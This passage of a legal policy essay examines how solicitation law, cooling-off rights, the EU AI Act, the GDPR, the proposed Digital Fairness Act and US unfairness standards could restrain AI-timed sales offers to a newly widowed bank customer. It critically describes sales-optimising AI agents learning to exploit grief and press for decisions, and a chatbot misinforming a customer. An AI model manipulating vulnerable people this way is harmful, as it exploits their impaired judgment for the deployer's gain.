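In February 1974, an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard that a young acquaintance, Carol McClintock, had been hurt in a car crash eleven days earlier. He visited her in hospital, where she was in traction, and asked her to hire him. She later signed a contract that gave him a third of whatever she recovered. He also visited her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, uninvited on the day she came home from hospital, and secretly recorded the conversation. Holbert, who was 18, told him she didn't really understand what was going on, but she answered "O.K." to the same terms. Both women eventually dismissed him, but McClintock still paid him $4,166.66 of her $12,500 insurance money to settle his lawsuit against her.

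Ohio suspended Ohralik from practice indefinitely. He objected that nobody had shown his visits harmed either woman, but in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the penalty. It held that a state may act to prevent harm in situations that tend to produce it, without proving harm each time. A lawyer who turns up in person can press for an immediate answer, and the victim's plight makes her easier to influence. Often nobody else is in the room, so the state would rarely be able to prove what happened. The Court also quoted a complaint that door-to-door selling takes from the buyer the decision "when, where, and how he will present himself to the marketplace". AI-timed outreach takes at least the "when" from the widow.

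### A letter about foreclosure

Ten years later, the Court treated letters differently. A Kentucky lawyer named Shapero wanted to write to people facing foreclosure on their homes. He planned to tell them that federal law might let them keep the house, and to urge them, "Call NOW, don't wait." At the time, Kentucky prohibited written advertisements "precipitated by a specific event" in the recipient's life, a phrase that nearly defines a life-event trigger. The state's supreme court replaced that rule with another that also banned targeted letters. The state court reasoned that a person in such trouble may feel overwhelmed and lose the ability to judge well.

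In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the ban. It said the homeowner would be just as overwhelmed when reading a newspaper advertisement, which Kentucky could not ban. The Court instead considered whether the means of communication made it likely that lawyers would exploit his condition. He could set a letter aside more easily than he could turn away a lawyer in his living room. The state could also require lawyers to file their letters with an agency that would check for abuses. The Court added that the state could not ban a letter "merely because it is more efficient" than a mass mailing.

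The remark about efficiency is right when a sender selects people for what they need, but less convincing when software selects them for how readily they buy, because the selection may be efficient partly by finding people whose judgment is impaired. Newspaper advertisements also reach people in trouble, but the advertiser hasn't picked the day when they are most likely to give in.

Outreach by an AI agent shares some features with both Shapero's letter and Ohralik's visits. The widow can ignore message B, the annuity offer on the eighth day, as easily as she could ignore a letter. If she replies, the agent can answer her objections at once and ask for a decision, much as Ohralik did. Unlike Ohralik's visits, the conversation leaves a complete transcript, so the difficulty of proving what happened is a weaker reason to ban it outright.

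### Thirty days in Florida

A Florida rule prohibited lawyers from writing to accident victims or their relatives within 30 days of the accident to seek work arising from it. A lawyer and his referral service, Went For It, sued. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four.

The Florida Bar had spent two years studying lawyers' advertising and gave the courts a 106-page summary. Lawyers were sending 700,000 letters a year in Florida, 40% of them to accident victims or survivors. In one survey, 54% of the public said contacting people about accidents violated their privacy. Among people who had received lawyers' letters, 45% thought the letters were meant to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people", and 27% said they now thought less of the legal profession and the courts. The summary also included complaints, such as one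 from a man who called it "despicable and inexcusable" that a lawyer had written to his mother three days after his father's funeral.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had dissented in Shapero's case, wrote for the majority. She said the earlier case was different because Kentucky had banned targeted letters at all times and offered no evidence of harm. Florida's ban lasted a month, during which lawyers could still advertise on television and billboards and send untargeted letters. The majority found no example of a victim who suffered because a lawyer's letter came too late.

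In his dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that the summary contained no actual surveys and little information about how the researchers had chosen their samples. By his count, at most 34 of its pages concerned letters, and only two of those summarised a study of Floridians' opinions of the letters. When a justice asked what a typical victim received in the post, the Bar's lawyer didn't know. The survey figures that the majority quoted also don't compare letters sent in the first month with later ones, so they are better evidence that people disliked lawyers' letters than that 30 days was the right waiting period.

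Kennedy's other main objection was that the rule restrained only one side. After an accident, someone may need to find witnesses and preserve evidence quickly. The other driver's insurer could send an adjuster to offer a settlement on the first day, while a lawyer who hoped to represent the victim had to wait a month to make contact. Victims with little education or knowledge of the legal system would lose most, since they were the least likely to find a lawyer on their own. The Court had noticed the problem of adjusters in Ohralik's case, but explained that adjusters were mostly outside the bar's authority.

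Kennedy also thought the problem would largely correct itself, because people don't hire lawyers who offend them. That may be true of crude letters, but a sales system that learns from responses would drop the messages that offend people and keep the ones that sell, including any that sell because the reader is too tired to compare prices.

The majority's result helps the widow more than its reasoning does. The majority accepted two harms, intrusion on people's grief and damage to lawyers' reputation, but did not find that victims who got early letters chose worse lawyers. It said the intrusion came from confronting people with their loss "while wounds are still open" to win their business. But a bank that offers the widow an annuity on the eighth day without mentioning the death may not upset her at all.

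### After a plane crash

In 1996, Congress set a waiting period for air disasters that applies to both sides, avoiding the one-sidedness Kennedy had complained about. Title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids lawyers and any potential party to the litigation, normally including the airline, from making unrequested contact with victims or their relatives about a possible injury or death claim before the 45th day after the accident. The period was 30 days until 2000. A parallel provision for rail accidents names the railway company and expressly covers settlement offers.

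The air-disaster law restricts only one subject of conversation, and it also protects offers of help. States may not stop the charity that coordinates support for families from providing emotional care in the first 30 days, and airlines remain free to assist passengers and their relatives.

Enforcing the ban is simpler than proving undue influence. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can sue under the U.S. Code to enforce it, and needs to show who wrote, about what and on which day. According to *The 45 Day Non Solicitation Rule in the Internet Age*, by the law firm Kreindler, authorities imposed fines for violations after the crash of Colgan Flight 3407 near Buffalo in 2009 and an earlier Comair crash in Kentucky. The US attorney there publicly asked families to report lawyers who had contacted them.

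### A right to cancel

Other laws allow the contact but give the buyer time to cancel the purchase. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* lets buyers cancel door-to-door purchases, including some made in hotels, workplaces and other temporary premises, until midnight on the third business day after the sale (§ 429.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, July 2026 version). A 2015 amendment, *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes*, kept the minimum purchase at $25 for sales in the buyer's home, where commenters had reported the most pressure, and raised it to $130 elsewhere. The FTC's 2026 *Regulatory Agenda* lists the rule among its current rulemakings but describes no change to it.

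The widow could not use this right to cancel her annuity. The rule excludes insurance, which normally includes annuities. It also excludes sales made entirely by post or telephone, and the FTC interprets it as excluding sales made entirely online. Most American states have separate "free look" periods for annuities, often ten to 30 days long.

EU law is more generous, generally giving consumers 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason from a contract made online, by phone or away from the trader's premises. Member states can extend this to 30 days when the trader visited someone's home uninvited. Rules that took effect in June 2026 for financial services sold at a distance give buyers 14 days for most products and 30 for personal pensions, and require online sellers to provide an easy way to withdraw on the site or app. Under a separate EU rule, each country sets a cancellation period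 of 14 to 30 days for life insurance, including annuities.

A right to cancel works best when the buyer's judgment recovers before the right expires. Someone who gave in to a pushy salesman on Monday may see things clearly on Tuesday. If the widow buys the annuity on the eighth day after her husband's death, a three-day right ends on about the eleventh day, a 14-day right on the 22nd and a 30-day right on the 38th. She may be no better able to judge the contract by then. She also has to act to get out of it, which is the problem the Italian competition authority saw in Compass Banca's offer to let borrowers cancel, and she is probably behind on her post.

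### Signs of harm and unwanted calls

Britain's Gambling Commission restricts contact based on signs of harm rather than for a fixed period. Online gambling companies must use their software to monitor things like spending and time spent gambling, and must stop marketing and new bonus offers to customers who show strong indicators of harm.

This approach covers trouble that has no clear start date, and it doesn't end on an arbitrary day. But each company defines strong indicators in its own procedures, and it loses revenue whenever it classifies a profitable customer as at risk. If unsubscribing reduces betting nearly as much as it seemed to in the Australian trial, that loss could be large. A bank that decided for itself which widows were too distressed for a sales message would have the same conflict of interest.

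The UK bans unrequested marketing calls about some products at all times, with some exceptions. Since September 2018, companies that manage claims, including injury claims, have needed a person's consent before making a marketing call. Since January 2019, unrequested marketing calls about pensions have also been illegal, except from authorised firms and pension schemes that have the person's consent or a suitable existing relationship with them. Nobody needs to know whether the person called is bereaved or injured to apply these bans. But they cover only phone calls, so they wouldn't stop a bank from sending message B through its app.

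### The bank's messages under a 30-day rule

If a legislature wanted to protect the widow for 30 days after her husband's death, the effect on the bank's messages would depend heavily on how it worded the rule.

| 30-day ban on | A: pension notice, day 8 | B: annuity, day 8 | D: annuity, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unrequested message about money | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Sales messages that relate to the death | Allowed | Allowed if it doesn't mention the death | Allowed |
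| Every unrequested sales message | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

The first version would keep message A from the widow for more than three weeks. She might need the survivor's pension to pay her rent and not know it exists. Kennedy's worry about accident victims applies more strongly here, because the bank gains nothing from telling her. Any waiting period therefore needs an exemption for messages like A.

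The second version is closest to Florida's rule, which applied to letters about the accident. That wording worked because a lawyer can hardly seek an injury case without mentioning the injury. An annuity offer doesn't need to mention a death, so a bank could comply by leaving it out. The rule would then give the bank a reason to hide why it had written.

The third version forbids message B, but the bank could abuse the exemption for A by adding a link to its annuities, or by having the agent steer the conversation to them once the widow replied. The Ohio rules that Ohralik broke offer a possible solution. They let a lawyer give a stranger unrequested advice about her rights, but generally didn't let him accept paid work that resulted from it. Similarly, a bank could tell the widow about the pension on the eighth day but couldn't use that message to make a sale during the waiting period. If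 she asked about annuities on her own initiative, it could answer.

The legislature also has to define when a bank counts as knowing about the death. If the ban applied only to banks that had formally recorded one, a bank could avoid it by letting an optimiser with no category for bereavement choose which customers to contact. But an ordinary mailing to every customer would break the law hundreds of times if the ban applied regardless of what the bank knew. The legislature could cover any bank that has a record of the death or uses data indicating that one is likely, such as a payment to a funeral director.

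Even a well-drafted rule would have an arbitrary end. In the invented experiment, sending the annuity offer on the eighth day instead of at six months produced 15 extra sales per 1,000 widows. Suppose that this advantage halves every 30 days. On the first permitted day, the 31st, it would be:

15 × (1/2)^(23/30) ≈ 9 extra sales per 1,000

The system would presumably learn to write on the 31st day, so the rule would prevent only about six of the 15 sales. Waiting until the 45th day would still leave about six sales, and reducing them to three would take a wait of about 11 weeks. If the advantage faded within a fortnight, 30 days would be longer than necessary. A legislature can't choose a sensible length without knowing how quickly the advantage fades, and banks are the most likely to have that information.

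A case-by-case standard has no such cutoff, because a court can weigh all the circumstances, as one did in Odorizzi's case. But that inquiry is expensive and starts after the harm. Few widows will sue over an annuity, and a bank's lawyers can't tell it in advance whether message B is legal. A fixed period seems better for the first weeks after a death, when the risk of harm is highest and most sales can wait. The general standards are still needed, because message C, with its 48-hour deadline, would be just as objectionable on the 31st day as on the eighth.

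### How much the First Amendment allows

An American legislature would also have to defend the rule as a restriction on speech. The usual test comes from Central Hudson (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. As the Court summarised the test in the Florida case, a state may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product if it has a substantial interest, the restriction directly and materially advances that interest, and the restriction is narrowly drawn. The state must supply evidence. Florida lost its ban on in-person solicitation by accountants in Edenfield v. Fane (1993) because it had neither studies nor even anecdotes to show that the practice did harm.

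Florida won two years later partly because it was protecting the reputation of a profession it licensed. The majority distinguished this from cases in which the government acts mainly out of paternalism. A law to stop widows from buying the wrong annuity looks more paternalistic. A legislature could instead justify such a law on privacy grounds and collect complaints from bereaved people, as the Florida Bar did, but most of those complaints would be about messages that mention the death.

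To justify a ban that covers message B, the legislature would need evidence about widows' decisions. It could require banks to disclose their sales by number of days since the death, and commission the quote-comparison test and the survey of regret described earlier. It would have to show that widows choose better on the 31st day than on the eighth, because otherwise the ban only postpones the mistake. The bank would argue that a longer right to cancel could achieve the same thing with less restriction, so the legislature would also want evidence on how many unhappy buyers use such rights. Finally, it would have to show that widows who want an annuity in the first month can easily find one.

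The Court has since become less receptive to laws of this kind. Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) concerned a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using pharmacy records of a doctor's prescriptions to market drugs to that doctor without the doctor's consent. Researchers could still use the same records. The Court struck the law down by six votes to three because it singled out marketing, and drug companies in particular. Kennedy, now writing for the majority, said that Vermont had "burdened a form of protected expression that it found too persuasive", a rationale uncomfortably close to the case against message B.

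The decision didn't overrule the Florida case, and a legislature could point to differences between Vermont's law and one protecting the bereaved. Kennedy stressed that doctors are sophisticated and experienced consumers. Few people would describe a widow that way when she is choosing her first annuity in the second week after a funeral. He also suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had protected the records generally and allowed only a few well-justified uses. A state could similarly restrict the use of an inferred death, allowing banks to use it only to close accounts, prevent fraud and tell survivors about benefits. A law that prohibited only its use in selling would resemble Vermont's. A ban on all sales messages to the recently bereaved would single out fewer speakers, but it would restrict much more speech, and the state would have more trouble showing that it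 was narrowly drawn.

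## Bans on exploiting vulnerability through profiling and AI

A waiting period limits when a company may write to someone. European law also limits how companies may choose and influence people, through bans in the EU's AI Act and restrictions on the use of sensitive data. These limits apply no matter how much time has passed, so a bank can't comply by programming its agent to wait until the 31st day. But most of them protect listed groups of people or listed kinds of data, so they may not cover a recent widow.

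### The two bans in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in a seriously harmful way. It protects everybody, and a regulator has to establish three things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour. The techniques must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and so cause her to make one she would not have made otherwise.
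3. That decision causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that these people are less able to protect themselves. The regulator still has to show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The maximum fine under either ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

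The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how it interprets both bans. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) reports that the Commission formally adopted guidelines that July. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission wants courts to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. No published decision seems to have applied either ban to a sales message yet.

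Message B, the annuity offer on the eighth day, could well meet the first condition for manipulation. The Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence". The second week after a husband's death is plausibly such a factor. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission, citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues on AI manipulation, thinks it covers systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban the same way. The word may therefore not protect a bank whose optimiser selected that week without being instructed to.

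The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company behind the system has taken precautions against serious harm. The bank might use this exception for the fifty random customers on whom its algorithm first tried message C, which had a 48-hour deadline. The bank could hardly use it for the widows the algorithm chose afterwards because the message had sold well.

### Lawful persuasion and significant harm

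The bans don't apply to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, where a system is open about its aims and how it works, gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it. Plenty of ordinary advertising would fail this standard, but that wouldn't make it illegal, because the regulator must still prove distortion and harm. The Commission also accepts that advertising personalised with AI is not manipulative in itself.

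One of its examples of manipulation is close to AI-timed outreach. A company secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are more likely to buy. Message B also depends on a hidden inference and a chosen moment, though the bank doesn't raise the price. Message A, the notice about a survivor's pension, would be easy to defend because the Commission accepts that a bank may take a customer's age or economic situation into account to support her.

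The Commission borrows its approach to distortion from the UCPD, including the option to consider a single recipient when a practice is highly personalised. Authorities need evidence that distortion is likely, but don't have to wait for it to happen. The earlier test, in which widows compare two annuity quotes, could provide that evidence too.

The requirement of significant harm is a more serious obstacle, and the UCPD has no such requirement. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. An annuity is hard to undo, which counts against the bank, but an ordinary annuity at an ordinary price may not harm its buyer at all.

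Suppose, with invented figures, that each widow who bought only because of the date ends up €5,000 worse off. The hypothetical bank has about 13,000 newly widowed customers a year, and writing on the eighth day produces 15 extra sales per 1,000:

13,000 × 15/1,000 × €5,000 = €975,000 a year

The Commission takes the total into account, but it also thinks the effect on each individual must be significant. Losing €5,000 would probably be significant for a widow with €40,000 in savings but might not be for one with €2 million. The calculation also requires working out how much worse off each buyer is, which may take decades if the product pays out until the buyer dies.

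### Why unemployment may count and grief may not

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities seems to fit the widow better, since it was written for people in a weak position, but its scope depends on what counts as a "specific social or economic situation". The AI Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The Commission says the category mainly covers lasting characteristics, but that temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may also count.

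It then excludes "situations such as grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person". "Grievances" seems out of place beside loneliness, and the drafters may have meant grief. Even if they didn't, their reason for the exclusion applies to grief, which almost everyone eventually experiences. Article 5(1)(b) may therefore protect a man who gets an expensive loan offer the week after he is laid off, but not a woman who gets an annuity offer the week after her husband dies.

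The Commission's reason for excluding grief is not very convincing, because almost anybody can also lose a job. The wording of the law is a better justification, since unemployment is plainly an economic situation and grief is a state of mind. But a regulator could get around the exclusion in several ways. The Commission says that "specific" can refer to a legal status, and widowhood is one. A widow who has lost most of her household income is also in a new economic situation. If she is 80, the regulator could rely on her age, since the Commission's examples include a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to target them with insurance offers.

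Each of these arguments changes what the regulator has to prove. The vulnerability must be due to the listed characteristic, so a regulator who relied on age would have to show that the system exploited a weakness associated with being 80. That would be hard to show if the system worked equally well on widows of 45. A regulator who cannot show it has to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which the Commission says may cover the exploitation of loneliness and similar states, and prove that the system used a manipulative technique.

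### Sensitive data and online platforms

European law also restricts the data companies can use to choose whom to contact. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership and sexual orientation. They don't include bereavement, divorce, unemployment or debt, which are among the most useful triggers for AI-timed outreach.

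Companies can fall under Article 9 without asking anyone about these subjects. As the data policy think tank CIPL (2026) describes, the Court of Justice has extended it to data from which someone can infer a sensitive characteristic with enough likelihood. In a 2024 case about the German pharmacy Lindenapotheke, for instance, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though a customer might be buying them for someone else. By the same logic, a payment to a psychiatric clinic indicates something about a bank customer's health, and a payment to a Jewish burial society probably reveals her religion.

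This could be a problem for a bank that feeds every card payment into its optimiser. In Meta Platforms (2023), the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at collection, Article 9 applies to the whole set. The bank could reply that it can separate them, and could remove payments to clinics and religious organisations before training its model. But it could still use a payment to an ordinary funeral director, followed by no further payments on one of the two cards, to choose the widow for message B.

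The Digital Services Act sets stricter limits for online platforms, services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish what their users post. Article 26 bans platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses these special categories, even with their consent. Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, as Osborne Clarke explain. A bank's own app isn't an online platform, so neither ban applies to messages the bank sends there. If the bank advertised to widows on Facebook instead, Facebook would have to comply.

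The GDPR does give the widow one strong right, which is to object to direct marketing at any time. If she objects, the bank must stop using her data for it and cannot weigh her objection against its own interests. But she would have to know about the right and use it during the two weeks when she is arranging a funeral.

### A gambler who ticked the box

The bank may also argue that the widow agreed to receive its marketing. A British case has tested whether consent counts when a person's condition impairs their ability to choose. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company sent him targeted marketing, and he lost a lot of money. After he recovered, he sued, claiming that the marketing had made him gamble more and that the company had used his data unlawfully.

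In January 2025, the High Court ruled in his favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but found that his gambling problem had compromised his autonomy so much that he hadn't consented freely. She said the case was finely balanced. If other courts had followed her, a company could have collected consent correctly and still broken the law because of a customer's state of mind that it couldn't see.

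On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned her decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). Lord Justice Warby held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box, and that courts must judge it objectively. They should ask whether the company gave clear information, whether the request was specific and unambiguous, and whether the company's relationship with its customers left them a real choice, rather than whether this particular customer could make a fully autonomous decision. Warby pointed out that a company would have no way of knowing if somebody ticked a box because a blackmailer was threatening them. The law also normally holds adults with mental capacity to their unwise decisions.

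The betting company and the Information Commissioner, the British data-protection regulator, had both proposed that a customer's vulnerability should matter if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The Court of Appeal rejected this compromise too, because judges would have to examine the company's state of mind as well as the customer's, and a company might have to prove that its customer was not impaired or that it had no reason to think the customer was.

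The widow probably agreed to the bank's marketing years ago, when her husband was alive and her judgment was fine, so her consent might have been valid even under the High Court's approach. Her complaint is about how the bank used that consent after he died. Data protection law separately requires companies to process data fairly, which bears directly on her complaint. Warby thought that processing a person's data might be unfair when the company "knew or should have known" that something "overbore their will or compromised their ability to choose".

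This is a promising argument against message B. Bereavement is an external factor of the kind Warby described, and the bank knew about the death or had strong evidence of it. Using an optimiser with no category for bereavement might not protect the bank, since "should have known" covers facts the bank could have found by checking. The widow would not have to show pressure, which undue influence under the UCPD requires. But she would still need evidence that grief compromised her ability to choose, and the research on ordinary grief is limited.

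Warby's remark was also only a suggestion, because RTM hadn't argued his case that way. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026) advises companies that notice signs of vulnerability to document how they respond. It also notes that RTM's separate claims about unfair processing still have to go back to the High Court. The ruling on consent may not be final, because the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of a further appeal on 28 September 2026. Its case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists whether consent has a subjective element as one of the issues, but doesn't specify which issues the Court will hear.

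### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

In its 2025 public consultation on the DFA, the European Commission listed advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" as a problem, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). Message B could be an example of this. The proposal that followed in November 2026 deals with such advertising less directly. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog sets out the proposal's three relevant articles.

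Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. This would extend the Digital Services Act's rule for online platforms to every trader with a website or app, without the exemption for practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers. The DFA would also list deceptive designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to that list without new legislation.

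Message C would probably break Article 10 if the agent showed it in the bank's app. For message B, the regulator would have to argue that choosing when an offer appears is part of operating the app. That seems a fair reading, since the app's owner decides what customers see and when. But the rule wouldn't cover the same offer in a letter, and people would still disagree about what counts as manipulation.

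Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses the GDPR's special categories of data. This would extend the Digital Services Act's limits to traders that aren't platforms. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) had recommended the rule on minors, with the same threshold, so that platforms and other traders would face the same restrictions.

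Grief and debt are not special categories, so Article 12 would not cover most AI-timed outreach. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, the study that accompanies the proposal, included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain that ban. A regulator could still pursue such advertising under Article 10 or the general clause, with its new wording about misfortune, but would have to prove in each case that the practice was likely to distort decisions.

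Article 13 would protect vulnerable adults, but only from certain prices. It would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling that is reasonably likely to cause harm, when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. If the bank offered the widow a worse annuity rate because its software predicted she wouldn't shop around, Article 13 could apply. It wouldn't apply to messages B and C, because the price in both is ordinary.

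The "reasonable certainty" threshold makes sense for a shop that has no idea who its customers are. It works less well for a company that acts on guesses. The hypothetical bank's detector correctly flagged 450 recently widowed customers and wrongly flagged about 1,000 others, so the chance that any flagged customer had just lost a spouse was:

450 ÷ (450 + 1,000) ≈ 31%

No court would call that reasonable certainty, but the bank finds it good enough to decide whom to contact. If the bank cut its false alarms to 10, the figure would rise to about 98%, and the bank would presumably have the knowledge that Article 13 requires. A less accurate detector would therefore expose the bank to less liability. Neither Article 12 nor Article 13 would oblige the bank to process more data to find out who is vulnerable. The GDPR's rule on sensitive data is stricter in this respect, because a likely inference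 can be enough for it to apply.

Lawmakers could fix this by making the rule depend on how a company uses its inference. A bank that selects customers because it infers they have probably been bereaved would have to treat them all as bereaved, including those whose spouses are alive. Companies that don't select customers this way would have no new duty.

Industry groups objected to the DFA before the Commission published it. In a joint letter, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and others said that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found that the evidence for the law was not robust enough. The opinion they cited, from October 2024, was about the Commission's review of existing consumer law, so it is weak evidence about the finished proposal. Their complaint is stronger against a ban on exploiting vulnerable moments, because few public studies measure the effect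 of timing. But the companies that could provide such evidence are among those the ban would restrict.

Albert, Sax and Helberger wanted the law to cover all unfair digital practices. Their argument about business incentives supports the broader ban that the Commission left out. If a system rewarded for sales will keep finding new ways to exploit people's weaknesses, a law that covers only minors, health data and prices will always leave some of those ways legal.

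The Commission would be able to enforce some of the new rules itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Member states would keep their freedom to set stricter rules for financial services, so a national parliament could ban annuity offers to the recently bereaved even if the DFA does not.

### Unfairness in American law

The United States has no general equivalent of these bans, but two broader standards can apply to companies that target people in difficulty. The first is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair practices under the test of substantial, unavoidable injury described earlier. The FTC can use public policy to support its case, but not as the main basis for it.

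In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said it intervenes when sellers obstruct people's ability to choose for themselves. One of its examples was "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers". Under the same statement, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a widow who found message B upsetting but didn't buy anything would be a poor basis for a case.

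In December 2014, the FTC applied the standard to people short of money when it sued the data broker LeapLab. According to the complaint, LeapLab bought payday-loan applications that included bank account numbers and sold about 5% of them to online lenders. It sold the rest for about 50 cents each to companies that had no legitimate need for them. Some buyers used the details for unsolicited sales offers, and one, Ideal Financial Solutions, allegedly took millions of dollars from people's accounts without permission.

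The injury in that case was obvious, and the applicants could not have avoided it because they didn't know who had their details. A 2016 settlement barred the defendants from selling sensitive personal information. The case is a useful precedent against brokers who sell lists of desperate people, but it offers little help to a widow who accepted a polite offer. She could have ignored message B, and she paid a normal price. The deadline in message C makes the injury a little harder to avoid, but probably not enough to change the result.

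The FTC also has no authority over banks, but federal banking regulators can apply the same unfairness standard to them. Federal law generally leaves the regulation of insurance, including most annuities, to the states.

### Taking unreasonable advantage

Congress created a second standard for consumer finance after the 2008 financial crisis. Under 12 U.S.C. 5531(d), a practice is "abusive" if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

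- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- her inability to protect her interests in choosing or using it
- her reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests

The second item comes closer to Wood's account of exploitation than any other rule discussed here. The regulator doesn't have to show deception, pressure or substantial injury, and the law doesn't list which causes of the inability count. A person who can't protect her interests because she hasn't slept since a funeral could qualify as easily as someone who can't read the contract. It is hard to decide which advantages are unreasonable, since every lender profits to some extent from knowing more than its customers.

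The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main agency that enforces the standard, used it in 2014 against the payday lender ACE Cash Express. The Bureau found that ACE had used threats and harassing calls to create an artificial sense of urgency among borrowers who had fallen behind, and had then encouraged them to take out new loans with new fees. ACE's training manual included a circular diagram in which a customer runs out of money, can't repay, hears from ACE and applies for another loan. In effect, ACE had documented its customers' failure to repay as a life-event trigger.

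ACE agreed to pay $5 million in refunds and a $5 million penalty without admitting the CFPB's findings. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the practice was abusive. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2023 policy statement that had explained the abusiveness standard in detail, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the statute, which state attorneys general can also enforce against companies such as payday lenders.

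The CFPB's authority generally excludes the business of insurance, so the abusive standard may not protect the widow from messages B and C, which offer an annuity. If they offered a loan, the standard would be the strongest American argument against them. For message B, the regulator could argue that the bank chose the week when she was least able to protect her interests. Message C resembles ACE's artificial urgency, though it is far gentler and its deadline is real.

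### The rules applied to messages B and C

| Rule | Whom it protects | What a regulator or claimant must show | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Everyone | Manipulative technique, material distortion and significant harm | Probably not caught, because harm is hard to prove | Possibly caught, if the purchase did serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable because of age, disability or a social or economic situation | Exploitation of that vulnerability, material distortion and significant harm | Not for grief alone | Not for grief alone |
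| GDPR, Article 9 | People whose sensitive data a company uses | Use of such data without explicit consent or another exception | Only if the bank used data such as health or religion | Same as B |
| GDPR fairness principle, as the Court of Appeal suggested | Everyone whose data a company uses | The company knew or should have known that something compromised the person's ability to choose | Arguably caught | More likely caught than B |
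| Digital Services Act, Articles 26 and 28 | Users of online platforms | Profiled advertising that uses sensitive data or targets minors | Not caught in the bank's own app | Not caught in the bank's own app |
| DFA, Article 10 (proposed) | Consumers who use a trader's website or app | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or distort decisions | Arguably caught | Probably caught |
| DFA, Article 12 (proposed) | Minors, and people whose sensitive data a trader uses | Profiled advertising, plus sensitive data or reasonable certainty that the person is a minor | Only if the bank used sensitive data | Same as B |
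| DFA, Article 13 (proposed) | Minors and vulnerable consumers | A harmful personalised price and reasonable certainty about the person's vulnerability | Not caught, because the price is ordinary | Not caught, because the price is ordinary |
| FTC Act, unfairness | US consumers | Substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Unlikely to be caught | Unlikely, but a stronger case than B |
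| 12 U.S.C. 5531(d), abusive practices | US users of consumer financial products, generally excluding insurance | Interference with understanding, or unreasonable advantage of a listed weakness | Not for an annuity, arguably for a loan | Not for an annuity, probably for a loan |

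## How these standards could bind persuasive AI agents

If message B, the annuity offer on the eighth day, breaks one of these rules, someone has to be accountable. The bank set the agent's goal, another company trained the language model, and an optimiser selected the day. The widow may also have her own AI agent, which read the offer before she did.

### Who answers for an agent

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could claim the airline's bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

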